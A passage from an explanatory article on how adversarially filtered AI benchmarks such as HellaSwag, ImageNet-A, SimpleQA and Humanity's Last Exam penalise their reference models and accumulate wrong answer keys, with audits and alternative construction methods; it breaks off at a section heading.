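A negative score means the models did better than the people. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, as stronger models were added to the comparison, and TrickMe's score fell sharply after 2020. A question that is hard for models and easy for people when written may later become easy for models too.

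The results also depend on who takes the test. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, a Bamboogle question, GPT-4 answered correctly and a human participant wrote "No idea". Bamboogle's participants were crowd workers, while AdvQA's included teams of trivia experts, so some of the difference between the two tests may come from who answered the questions. Sung and colleagues also built AdvQA themselves and gave prizes to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores, which makes its first place less surprising.

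The more recent *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) compares how people and models respond as questions get harder. Mosolova and Seddah collected 8,640 French quiz questions on 288 topics, each marked as beginner, confirmed or expert for human players, and tested 30 open-weight models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The models' average score fell with difficulty, as it would for people, from 60% on beginner questions to 52% on confirmed and 48% on expert.

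The results for individual topics were different. The researchers gave five French speakers the questions from the six topics where the models' average scores were highest and the six where they were lowest. The models did better than the people on their six best topics but worse on their six worst. On those worst topics, the people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, even on beginner questions.

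The flat line partly results from how the researchers chose the topics. A model that averages about 25% on a topic can do well on the beginner questions only if it does worse than chance on the others. Choosing topics by the models' scores also put the models at a disadvantage, just as filtering on their errors would. The human averages are rough because they come from only five people. But the models still failed beginner questions, which shows that a question easy for people can be at or beyond the limit of what many models know.

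The two kinds of difficulty can differ widely on individual questions. All 30 models correctly gave the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, a town in India. Only four correctly identified what appears on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant. A filter that used almost any of these models would drop the Auroville question and keep the Katniss question, which fans of the films could answer.

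## What benchmarks built this way show in use

Scores from models that did not exist when a benchmark was built help show where its difficulty came from. If these scores stay low while models improve on other tests, the questions were probably hard in themselves. If they rise sharply as soon as a new kind of model arrives, much of the difficulty may have been specific to the reference model and its contemporaries, although a real advance in ability would produce much the same pattern.

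### One task, two filters

SWAG stayed hard for about two months, until BERT raised the best score from 59% to 86%, close to the human score of 88%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites this as evidence that filtering can produce a test that is hard only for a particular class of existing models.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how BERT had done so well on SWAG by training and testing it on altered versions of the questions. BERT scored 86.7% on intact questions and 74.8% when it saw only the four endings, without the scene. Shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than ten points. With both changes, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best model at SWAG's launch had scored on intact questions.

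Some endings would be absurd in any scene, so a reader can reject them without knowing the scene. But when the words are also shuffled, little except vocabulary is left to go on. BERT had evidently learned what machine-written endings look like, using cues that SWAG's deliberately weak classifiers could not detect. Earlier models scored only 59% partly because they missed those cues, and BERT scored 86% partly because it found them, so neither score was a good measure of common sense.

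To be hard for BERT, SWAG needed more convincing wrong endings as well as a stronger filter. Zellers and colleagues reran the filtering loop on the same kind of wrong endings, with BERT-Large in place of the four small classifiers, and BERT's accuracy settled at about 75%. Filtering can only select from the endings it is given, and the small language model that wrote them produced too few convincing ones. When GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, wrote the endings, the same loop pushed BERT's accuracy below 30%, close to chance.

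HellaSwag used GPT to generate endings and BERT-Large as the reference model. Its scenes came from video captions and WikiHow's how-to articles. The WikiHow part worked well. With two-sentence endings, BERT scored about 41% after filtering, while people scored 93.5%.

After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on the video captions, no better than guessing, but people scored only 60%, so many of the surviving "wrong" endings must have been about as plausible as the real one. Crowd workers then rated the endings, and the builders replaced the wrong endings that seemed realistic and kept the 25,000 scenes on which workers agreed most. On the finished video questions, people scored 94% and BERT-Large scored 52%, about twice what BERT had scored before people removed the unfair endings.

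The table compares the finished test with SWAG. ESIM+ELMo is the model that had led on SWAG at launch.

| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 86% | 47.3% |
| ESIM+ELMo | 59% | 33.3% |
| People | 88% | 95.6% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

BERT-Large had the highest score of any model on HellaSwag, although it was the reference model. It scored above zero, unlike a model tested only on its own failures, because the filter replaced wrong endings instead of selecting questions, and because BERT then trained on the finished dataset. Zellers and colleagues concluded that making the test adversarial for BERT also seemed to make it adversarial for every other model.

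The scores show that HellaSwag was hard for every model of the time. Whether the filter lowered BERT's score more than other models' scores depends on the measure. BERT lost 39 points between SWAG and HellaSwag while ESIM+ELMo lost 26, but BERT kept 37% of its margin over guessing and ESIM+ELMo kept only 24%. HellaSwag also has different source texts and longer endings, so neither comparison isolates the filter's effect.

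HellaSwag's low scores did not last much longer than SWAG's. RoBERTa, which Facebook released later in 2019, scored about 85%. It has nearly the same design as BERT, the reference model, but had much more training, so similarity to the reference model did not keep scores low for long. Models took more than three years to gain the last ten points and match people. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 95.3%.

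### The knee in ImageNet-A

Image classification has many more models to compare, so it shows more clearly what happens when models outperform the reference model. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 of ImageNet's categories. Their reference model was ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, in two slightly different versions. The filter tested ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph and removed the photograph if ResNet-50 got any crop right, or if either version gave the right category more than 15% confidence. The researchers then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and chose clear images by hand. They started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated misclassifications left 1,452, and they picked 80.

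People can still recognise the pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students were right about 90% of the time, roughly what ordinary classifiers score on standard ImageNet photographs of these categories. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, compared with 0.5% for guessing. A retrained reference model usually gets some of the items right because the first run missed them by chance. This one got very few right, probably because the strict rule had already removed most photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong only some of the time.

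Other models also did badly. DenseNet-121 scored 2.2%, VGG-19 scored 2.1%, and the much larger ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as evidence that image classifiers share weaknesses. The best model they tested was DeiT-base, which has a different architecture and scored 28.2%.

Taori and colleagues compared the ImageNet and ImageNet-A scores of 204 classifiers. The graph of these scores bends sharply at ResNet-50, which they call a "knee". Models that score below ResNet-50 on ImageNet perform near chance on ImageNet-A. For models well above it, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

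Selection alone can produce this shape. If the photographs formed a strict ladder of difficulty, like the one described earlier, models weaker than the reference model would get none of the filtered photographs right, and any extra photographs a stronger model got right would all be filtered ones. About 11% of the dragonfly photographs survived the automatic filter. If a filtered test were 11% of its pool, each extra point a stronger model gained on the pool would add about nine points on the test. This only roughly explains the slope that Taori and colleagues found, because ImageNet-A's photographs did not come from ImageNet and its builders made further selections by hand.

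The same study included ImageNetV2, for which researchers collected new photographs by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, without selecting for any model's failures. Models initially lost far fewer points on it than on ImageNet-A, but this smaller gap was more persistent in later models. Among models trained on extra data, the largest improvement reduced the gap only from 8.6 to 7.5 points and required a private set of 300 million images. Taori and colleagues concluded that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce a harder shift away from the standard test.

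The knee also makes ImageNet-A less useful for comparing weak models. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, scored 1.8% on it, almost the same as ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 is several years newer and far more accurate on ordinary photographs.

Above the knee, ordinary accuracy predicts ImageNet-A scores only for models with similar training. OpenAI's CLIP learned from images and captions on the web instead of ImageNet's labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-101. Both scored 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on ImageNet-A, CLIP scored 77.1% and the ResNet 2.7%.

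Some of that gap reflects a real difference. CLIP was also about 40 points ahead on ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects in unusual positions that was not adversarially filtered. But its lead was largest, at 74 points, on the test built from a ResNet's failures. The two models resemble A2 and B in the earlier example, which tied on the pool but were far apart on the filtered test.

### Checking the filter against a rival

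In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether their filter had made SimpleQA hard only for models from their own company, OpenAI. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. For each draft question, the writer saw answers from four OpenAI models and could continue only if at least one was wrong. For most of the project, all four were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, one was the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in slightly easier questions so that the test would be informative about smaller models. A second person also had to reach the same answer to each question independently.

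This rule is much weaker than requiring every model to fail. The table shows how often a question would pass the filter under each rule if the four answers were independent and each had the same chance of being right.

| Chance that each answer is right | Kept if at least one of four is wrong | Kept if all four are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | Almost never |
| 80% | 59% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
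| 20% | 99.8% | 41% |

SimpleQA's rule mainly removes questions that GPT-4 models almost always get right. It keeps many that they usually get right, so the penalty for OpenAI's models should be smaller than on a test made only of questions they all got wrong. At launch, the leading models scored as follows.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Correct when attempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 47.0% |
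| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 38.8% |

(GPT-4o's last figure should be slightly higher than its first, because it skipped 1% of the questions, so the paper must contain a small error.)

Wei and colleagues called Claude's scores a good sanity check. If the questions had been hard only for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude models should have scored well on them, and they didn't. That is good evidence against an extreme bias, but it can't rule out a moderate one, because nobody knows how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would have compared on the questions the writers had to abandon.

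The published scores don't show how much the filter changed the gap between two models, because they would be the same whatever the models scored on the abandoned questions. On 1,000 questions from the finished test, GPT-4o gets 382 right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 289, a lead of 9.3 points. Assume that the writers abandoned another 300 questions because all four OpenAI models answered them correctly, and that GPT-4o would get all 300 right. If Claude would get 270 of them right, GPT-4o's lead on the full 1,300 is 9.5 points, so the filter has hardly changed it. If Claude would get only 150 right, the lead is 18.7 points, and the filter has cut it in half.

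The comparison is harder still because the models declined to answer at different rates. GPT-4o almost always gave an answer, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined more than a third of the questions. If Claude had guessed on those and been right 27% of the time, it would have matched GPT-4o's share of correct answers. Claude was more accurate on the questions it attempted, but that isn't a fairer measure, because it presumably skipped the questions where its confidence was lowest. Which model leads therefore depends on how one scores declined questions, and a filtering penalty of a few points would be hard to spot.

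*ARCH-B* (2026), the Architectural Representation, Comprehension and Hierarchy Benchmark, reports a more detailed check. Its builders grouped the questions by how many of their four screening models answered correctly, then measured the accuracy of all the other tested models on each group.

| Screening models that were right | Questions | Accuracy of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| None of four | 33 | 28.7% |
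| One of four | 77 | 41.4% |
| Two of four | 244 | 59.0% |

Questions that were harder for the screening models were also harder for the other models. The paper concludes that the difficulty generalised and did not reflect weaknesses specific to the screening models. The results support the first conclusion well, but the second does not follow. The screening models averaged 40% over these 354 questions, a result of how the groups are defined, and the other models averaged 52%. The other models may have been better, or the selection may have lowered the screening models' scores by about 12 points. Both explanations are compatible with difficulty rising for all the models. To distinguish them, the builders would need to compare the same models on questions they had not selected this way.

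### Stopping at 70 percent

Kazemi and colleagues built BIG-Bench Extra Hard by revising whole tasks until both of their reference models scored below 70%, rather than by keeping individual questions that a model had missed. The reference models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasons before answering. The team chose them partly for their speed, which allowed many rounds of revision.

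This should lower the reference models' scores less than selecting their failures one by one. Nearly all the tasks have 200 questions, so luck on single questions mostly averages out, and a reference model's score of 69% on a finished task is not far below what it might have been. Bias can still enter through the kind of difficulty the builders add.

The clearest example is the logic task described earlier, in which factual sentences were added to stop the reference model from using Python. On the finished task, every general-purpose model scored between 18% and 27%, compared with 20% for guessing. The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini scored 55.5% and 67%.

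Kazemi and colleagues acknowledged this bias and tried to limit it by choosing strong reference models and not tailoring the tasks too closely to those models' mistakes. For most tasks they looked only at the models' scores, but for some, including this one, they had to examine how a model reached its answers.

The results show no sign of a severe penalty. On the main measure, the Gemini reasoning model scored 20.2%, well behind o3-mini at 44.8% but ahead of DeepSeek R1 at 6.8%. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 9.8%.

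R1's low score has more to do with the measure than with the choice of reference model. The benchmark combines the 23 task scores with a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the worst ones. The builders add one point to each score so that a zero does not make the calculation impossible, then compute

23 ÷ (1/(a₁ + 1) + 1/(a₂ + 1) + … + 1/(a₂₃ + 1))

where each a is the percentage score on a task. R1 scored zero on two tasks, and those two account for about 59% of the sum in its denominator. If it had scored 10% on each of them instead, its overall result would have been about 15%. Its plain average over the tasks was about 35%, compared with 24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which beats it on the harmonic mean. Kazemi and colleagues found that scores below guessing mostly came from models that ran out of room or began to produce degenerate text before they reached an answer.

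The reference model's lead over R1 is therefore poor evidence that the construction was fair, because it mainly reflects R1's complete failure on a few tasks. The much larger lead of o3-mini doesn't show that the construction was unfair either, since o3-mini may have been the better reasoner. Either Gemini model might have scored higher on tasks developed against o3-mini, but nobody built that version.

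### From single figures to 74 percent

*Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 questions, and its organisers rejected any question that leading models could answer. At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) says these first results differed so much from those on other benchmarks because of the screening.

Less than two years later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the exam with tools. That is major progress on very hard questions, but the score isn't directly comparable with the launch scores, which came from models without tools. Most of the questions have also been public since early 2025, so some could have been in later models' training data. The organisers kept a private set of questions to check for this.

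Selection also makes gains look larger, as it did with ImageNet-A. Suppose the screening models could answer half of all the questions that experts submitted. A score of 5% on the exam would then correspond to 52.5% on the full set of submissions, and a score of 74.2% to about 87%, assuming the new model can answer everything the old ones could. The gain would be 69 points on the exam but 35 on the full set. Both figures would be correct, but only the second measures progress on the kind of question that experts think to ask.

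Faulty questions matter more when scores are high. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) found errors in 86 of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions, so a perfect score may not be a sensible target.

The exam's findings about confidence need similar care. It reports that every model gave wrong answers with high confidence, with calibration errors (the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right) above 70%. Screening can produce such a gap even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. If a builder keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong, the model still has 90% confidence in each answer but gets none right, a gap of 90 points. The models at launch may well have been overconfident, but a test made of questions that such models had failed will exaggerate the problem. SimpleQA also found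 that models overstated their confidence, and its weaker filter should have distorted that result less.

The screening models are now several generations old, and nobody is choosing between GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5.2, but the screening models' successors may still share some of their blind spots. Using several screening models probably spreads the penalty across more companies, though not necessarily equally. A model loses little relative to the others on a question they would all miss. A model with unusual errors can lose more, but only if those errors were enough to let a question in. That rarely happened with this exam, because every screening model had to fail a question before it was included.

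### Easy questions that a model once missed

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has the opposite rule. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that most people find easy and that make a model's failure look absurd. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

The builders gave each draft question four times to each of five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. A question passed this filter if any model got it wrong at least once. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that it needed no special knowledge and that a failure would be shocking. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 groups, each made up of one of these seed questions and three close variants.

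A question passes the filter if any of the five models' 20 answers is wrong. Even a question that each model gets right 97% of the time would pass in 46% of cases, if errors were independent. The exam therefore includes questions that leading models usually get right. The five best of the 18 models tested were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts.

The difficulty comes from the scoring. The main measure gives credit for a group only if the model is consistently right across repeated attempts and across the variants. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five solved every group under a more lenient rule that allowed several attempts, so they were nearly always able to find the right answer but did not always do so.

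OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, points out that no model from the exam's own maker came first. This isn't clear evidence of fairness, because the selection rule could have contributed to the result. Two of the five screening models were Google's, and one of those, Flash-Lite, is a small model that probably makes mistakes more often than the rest. If many questions entered because of its mistakes, and larger Gemini models share some of them, Google may have made the exam slightly harder for its own models. GPT-6.2 Astra is also newer than any of the screening models and may simply be more reliable. The overall scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but a breakdown by the model that let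 each question in, like the one Staab and colleagues made for their bias benchmark, would help.

The exam also can't show how often models fail at simple tasks in everyday use, because its builders discarded any draft question that all five models answered correctly every time. Those are the simple tasks on which models are most reliable. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, but that share depends on how many visual questions passed the filter as well as on how badly models see.

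The strict scoring measure depends less on the choice of reference model, because a benchmark builder could apply it to any set of easy questions, including one that no model had screened. Scores would be higher on an unscreened set, and a failure rate of a few percent would be better evidence of how models perform in ordinary use.

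## Checks of the answer keys of filtered benchmarks

In theory, a filter that keeps the questions a strong model gets wrong also collects questions with wrong answer keys. To find out how often this happens in a real benchmark, experts have to work through the questions and compare their answers with the key. Several groups have done this for Humanity's Last Exam, including FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature.

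### How questions got into the exam

According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, writers submitted each question with an answer and a rationale, and the organisers tested leading models on the question. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and only those went to expert reviewers. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions, along with co-authorship of the paper.

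Reviewers had to judge whether a question was precise, difficult and within its field, but they did not have to verify the full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is often too short to find the literature behind a research-level question, let alone read it. A question could therefore pass review even if only its writer had worked out the answer.

The filter also removed a warning that exam writers normally get. When a strong student disagrees with a draft answer key, the examiner checks the key. Here, writers could submit a question only if the models disagreed with the key, so a question with a wrong key could pass the filter just as a hard question could.

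*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question on which this may well have happened. In speculative decoding, a second model drafts text to speed up the main model. The main model accepts each drafted word with probability min(1, P_main ÷ P_draft), where P_main and P_draft are the probabilities the two models give the word. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when both models are the same. The ratio is then always 1, so the rate is exactly 1. The official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that the hardware may round the two calculations slightly differently. A model that applied the formula correctly would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter.

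After publication, Scale AI, which organised the exam with the Center for AI Safety, offered a bounty for reports of major errors. The organisers also removed questions that models with web search could answer, and Scale Labs reports that they replaced some of these from a backup pool. Removing them may have raised the share of wrong keys. A model with web search is much more likely to find the official answer if published sources agree with it than if they contradict it, so the keys were probably more accurate for the removed questions than for the ones that stayed.

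### Why the estimates differ

The checks used different samples and different standards.

| Check | Questions | Who judged | What counted against a question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, July 2025 | Text-only chemistry and biology | Human experts, with the company's AI tools | Published research directly contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Organisers, whole exam | Public set | Experts | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
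| Organisers, narrower check | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts | The same | About 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| Zhai and colleagues, 2026 | All 2,500 | Outside specialists, models and in-house experts | No positive evidence that the question and answer are sound | 27% confirmed, 46% revised, 28% unresolved |

FutureHouse gave its figure a margin of error of 3.7 points. One question it criticised asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have only made five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its own checks.

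In response, the organisers reviewed a similar set of subjects themselves and added the results to their paper. They attributed much of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% to the counting rule. Their figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which they said was close to FutureHouse's method. The remaining four points are only slightly more than FutureHouse's margin of error. The samples also differed, because the organisers included health questions.

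An invented example shows how much the rule for flagging a question matters. Suppose 150 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and three experts review each question. Each expert notices a wrong key 70% of the time and mistakenly rejects a correct one 10% of the time. If one rejection is enough to flag a question, the experts flag about 376, more than twice the true number, and most of those have correct keys. If two of the three experts must reject the key, they flag about 141. That total is close to the true number, but about 24 of the flagged questions have correct keys and about 32 wrong keys go unnoticed.

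The organisers responded that other expert-level benchmarks show similar disagreement, and that physicians often disagree about complex health topics. That may well be true, and it is a reason not to call every disputed answer an error. But the organisers had told reviewers that each question should have one objectively correct answer. If qualified people can't agree on the answer, a model's failure to match the key is weak evidence about what the model knows.

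### Rechecking all 2,500 questions

Zhai and colleagues had outside specialists, mostly with master's degrees or doctorates, separately judge each question, its answer and its rationale. Several models also tried each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Strong disagreement between the models and the key was a reason to recheck a question, whereas in the original filter it had been a reason to keep one. Only 668 questions passed unchanged.

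Two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and a final reviewer chose between the corrections or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 unresolved.

The 73% includes questions that may not have been faulty. Some had only their rationales revised, which doesn't affect scores. Others stayed unresolved because the team lacked the expertise to settle them, and many of those may be fine. Some of the unresolved questions are probably wrong, though, because most of the physics questions that failed the first check stayed unresolved, and the separate audit mentioned earlier found errors in many physics questions.

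The models' scores better indicate how many faults affected marking. The table shows text-only results, averaged over five attempts at each question. "Corrected questions" are those whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
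| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

(The identical original scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max may be a copying error, since the paper's text gives a slightly larger gain for Qwen.)

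Gemini gained 29.9 points on the corrected questions and 7.8 points on the whole exam. If the corrections account for the whole gain, those questions make up about 7.8 ÷ 29.9, or 26%, of the text-only exam. Four other models' results also give about 26%, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%. This estimate is close to FutureHouse's figure, although the estimate covers every subject and some of the corrections only fixed notation.

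Once corrected, these questions were also easier for most models than the rest of the exam. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on them and, by the same arithmetic, about 40% on the unchanged text-only questions. For Grok, the figures are 43% and 24%. This would be expected if many of the faulty questions were never especially hard and passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong.

This pattern has other possible explanations. Models suggested some of the repairs, and experts saw those suggestions, so the new key may lean towards answers that models tend to give. The unchanged questions include the unresolved ones, and any wrong keys among those would lower the scores. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but there is no obvious sign that they favoured their own model, since its gain was ordinary.

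The corrections also affected the exam's findings about overconfidence. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points. Some of the confident answers that had been marked wrong were evidently right. Models also tended to be less confident on questions with faulty wording, and their average confidence on these questions rose by 2 to 11 points after the repair. A benchmark builder could use low confidence as one sign that a question needs checking, though models are often less confident on hard questions too.

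### SimpleQA and HellaSwag

After two people had agreed on each SimpleQA answer, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions to estimate how many errors remained. This person's answers differed from the key on 5.6% of them. About half of the differences came from mistakes by the third person or the automatic grader, and the rest from real faults, such as ambiguous wording or conflicting sources. Wei and colleagues therefore estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

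That is a sixth of the organisers' 18% for biology, chemistry and health in Humanity's Last Exam. The second answer probably helped a lot, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. SimpleQA asks for short facts that a person can look up, while checking a research question may take hours. SimpleQA's filter was also much weaker, so it should have raised the share of wrong keys less.

A 3% error rate still left some incorrect labels to fix. In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions. They cited incorrect labels as one reason, but they also removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, so the 3,326 questions they left out can't be taken as a count of errors.

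HellaSwag's filter selected the wrong endings, so the most likely fault is a "wrong" ending that is as good as the official one. *What the HellaSwag?*, a 2025 audit by Pavel Chizhov and colleagues, found such endings, along with typos, ungrammatical text and misleading prompts. Only the equally good endings are an obvious result of filtering. Typos can come from the source texts, and ungrammatical text can come from the language model that wrote the wrong endings.

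The auditors also tested models on the endings alone, and with the scene replaced by "lorem ipsum" filler. More than 65% of the models' choices were the same as with the real scene. Some must have matched by chance, and an ending that suits its scene may also read better than the others on its own. But if the scene makes so little difference to a model's choices, the model's score is weak evidence that it understands what happens next. BERT had behaved similarly on SWAG.

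Most of the key can still be correct despite these faults. When HellaSwag came out, people agreed with nearly all of its official answers, and a badly written question can still have one clearly best ending. The audit weakens the claim that HellaSwag tests common sense more than it weakens the claim that its answers are usually correct.

### The filter and its rivals

An audit of a finished benchmark can show how many of its questions are faulty. It can't show how many of those are there because of the filter, since the same faults may have been just as common among the questions that the filter removed. Measuring the filter's effect would require auditing both the kept and the removed questions.

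Guo could compare the ImageNet photographs that the filters kept with those they removed, because the removed photographs still had labels. Selection alone greatly raised the share of wrong labels. No audit of Humanity's Last Exam has compared its accepted questions with its rejected ones in this way.

The final error rate could reach 18% even if only a small share of the submissions had wrong keys. If 13,000 questions survived out of 70,000 attempts, the filter kept about 19% of the attempts. By Guo's formula, 3.3% of the submissions would need to have had wrong keys if the filter kept all of those questions, or 6.7% if it kept half. Either rate would be unremarkable for difficult questions from volunteers. The calculation is rough because writers could rework a question and try again, and because reviewers later cut the 13,000 questions to a few thousand.

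Weak review is the most obvious alternative explanation for the wrong keys, but review and filtering both affect how many remain. Reviewers who worked out every answer themselves would have caught many of the wrong keys, however the questions were selected, and SimpleQA's low error rate fits this explanation. A strict filter raises the share of wrong keys among the questions reviewers see, so a strictly filtered benchmark needs stricter review than an ordinary exam.

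FutureHouse argued that requiring writers to defeat the models led to trick questions that confused even the people writing and checking them. Prizes went to the best-rated questions, which gave writers a reason to be careful, but a question that the models could answer could not win. A writer who knew the field well but couldn't think of a harder problem might have resorted to an obscure exception or an unusual reading of a word, as in the question about the rarest noble gas.

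This explanation is difficult to separate from the filter, because writers had a reason to write trick questions only if a question had to stump a model to be accepted. Comparing accepted questions with rejected ones would show the effect of selection, but not how the filter changed what people wrote. Measuring that change would require a second group of writers who received the same pay and instructions but never saw a model's answers. Reviewers could then check both groups' questions without knowing which group wrote them.

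The subject matter may also explain some of the faulty keys. Experts make mistakes at the edge of their field, and few people can check a question that few can answer. If so, an equally difficult exam written without a filter would also have many faulty keys. But if this were the whole explanation, the faults would be most common among the hardest questions, and the corrected questions are easy. This is only moderate evidence, because there are other possible reasons for the scores on those questions.

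### What faulty keys do to a comparison

When an answer key is wrong, a model that shares the question writer's mistake scores higher than one that knows the right answer. One of FutureHouse's examples is a question about how long a pharmacist may keep a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant standard as allowing one hour only for vials, so the ampoule must be used immediately. They concluded that the confusion probably came from a set of slides on the web, and noted that AI research tools that find those slides often repeat the official answer.

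The corrections by Zhai and colleagues may show an effect of this kind across many questions. On the faulty questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.6 points higher than GPT-5.2 before the corrections and 2.3 points lower afterwards. Some of its earlier lead may have come from matching wrong answers in the key, although it could also have coped better with badly worded questions whose answers were right. On the whole exam, its lead fell from 5.6 points to 3.5, and the order of the seven models stayed the same.

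Wrong keys have a larger effect as models approach the highest score that a correct solver could get. On the faulty questions, models earned 17% to 40% as many points before the corrections as after them. A solver that always gave the right answer, if affected to the same degree, would have scored about 78% to 84% on the original text-only exam, and less if any of the unresolved questions also have wrong keys. Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% with tools is already close to this range. Further gains could come from better answers or from learning the mistakes in the published key. Credit on questions whose keys are known to be wrong could be a warning that a model has seen the answers, unless it could have picked up the same mistake elsewhere.

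In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its index of model ability with HLE-Diamond, a smaller, refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam's original organisers. *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%.

Both models scored 78% on the reasoning questions, so for each model, at most 22% of those questions can have keys that marked a correct answer wrong. On the knowledge questions they scored 58% and 50%. Artificial Analysis takes this to mean that knowledge questions are harder for leading models, which is the natural explanation. But a larger share of faulty keys among the knowledge questions would produce the same gap, and several of the answers that FutureHouse disputed concerned obscure facts. Experts could test the two explanations by checking a random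 sample of both kinds of question. If they checked only the questions that the models missed, they would find an inflated share of wrong keys, because selecting missed questions also selects for wrong keys, as it did in the original filter.

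## Other ways to build a hard benchmark, and ways to reduce the bias

Adversarial filtering selects questions based on a model's failures, which penalizes that model and causes wrong answer keys to accumulate. A benchmark builder can use another measure of difficulty, or keep the filter and try to limit its side effects.

### Questions people really ask

One option is to collect questions that people asked for their own reasons. Natural Questions, for example, is a reading test made from queries that people typed into Google. No model's errors affect which questions are included, and the mix of questions resembles at least one real task.

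Questions collected from a single product's users reflect only the mix that product receives. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, by Bowman and Dahl, points out that what people ask depends on what they think the product can do. Some tasks have no natural supply of questions, since hardly anyone writes pairs of sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first. Real questions can also lack a single answer. In Natural Questions, 36% of the short answers that annotators gave differed significantly from the majority's answer.

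The main problem with sampling real use, for a builder who wants headroom, is that most real questions are easy. If a leading model answers 98% of them correctly, it gets only about 20 wrong in a sample of 1,000. A rival that answers 98.5% correctly would get about five more right, a gap that could easily be luck. Finding 500 questions that the leading model fails would mean checking its answers to about 25,000. But a sample of real use, with the easy questions included, is the most direct way to learn how often a model fails in practice.

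### Questions that experts pass and others fail

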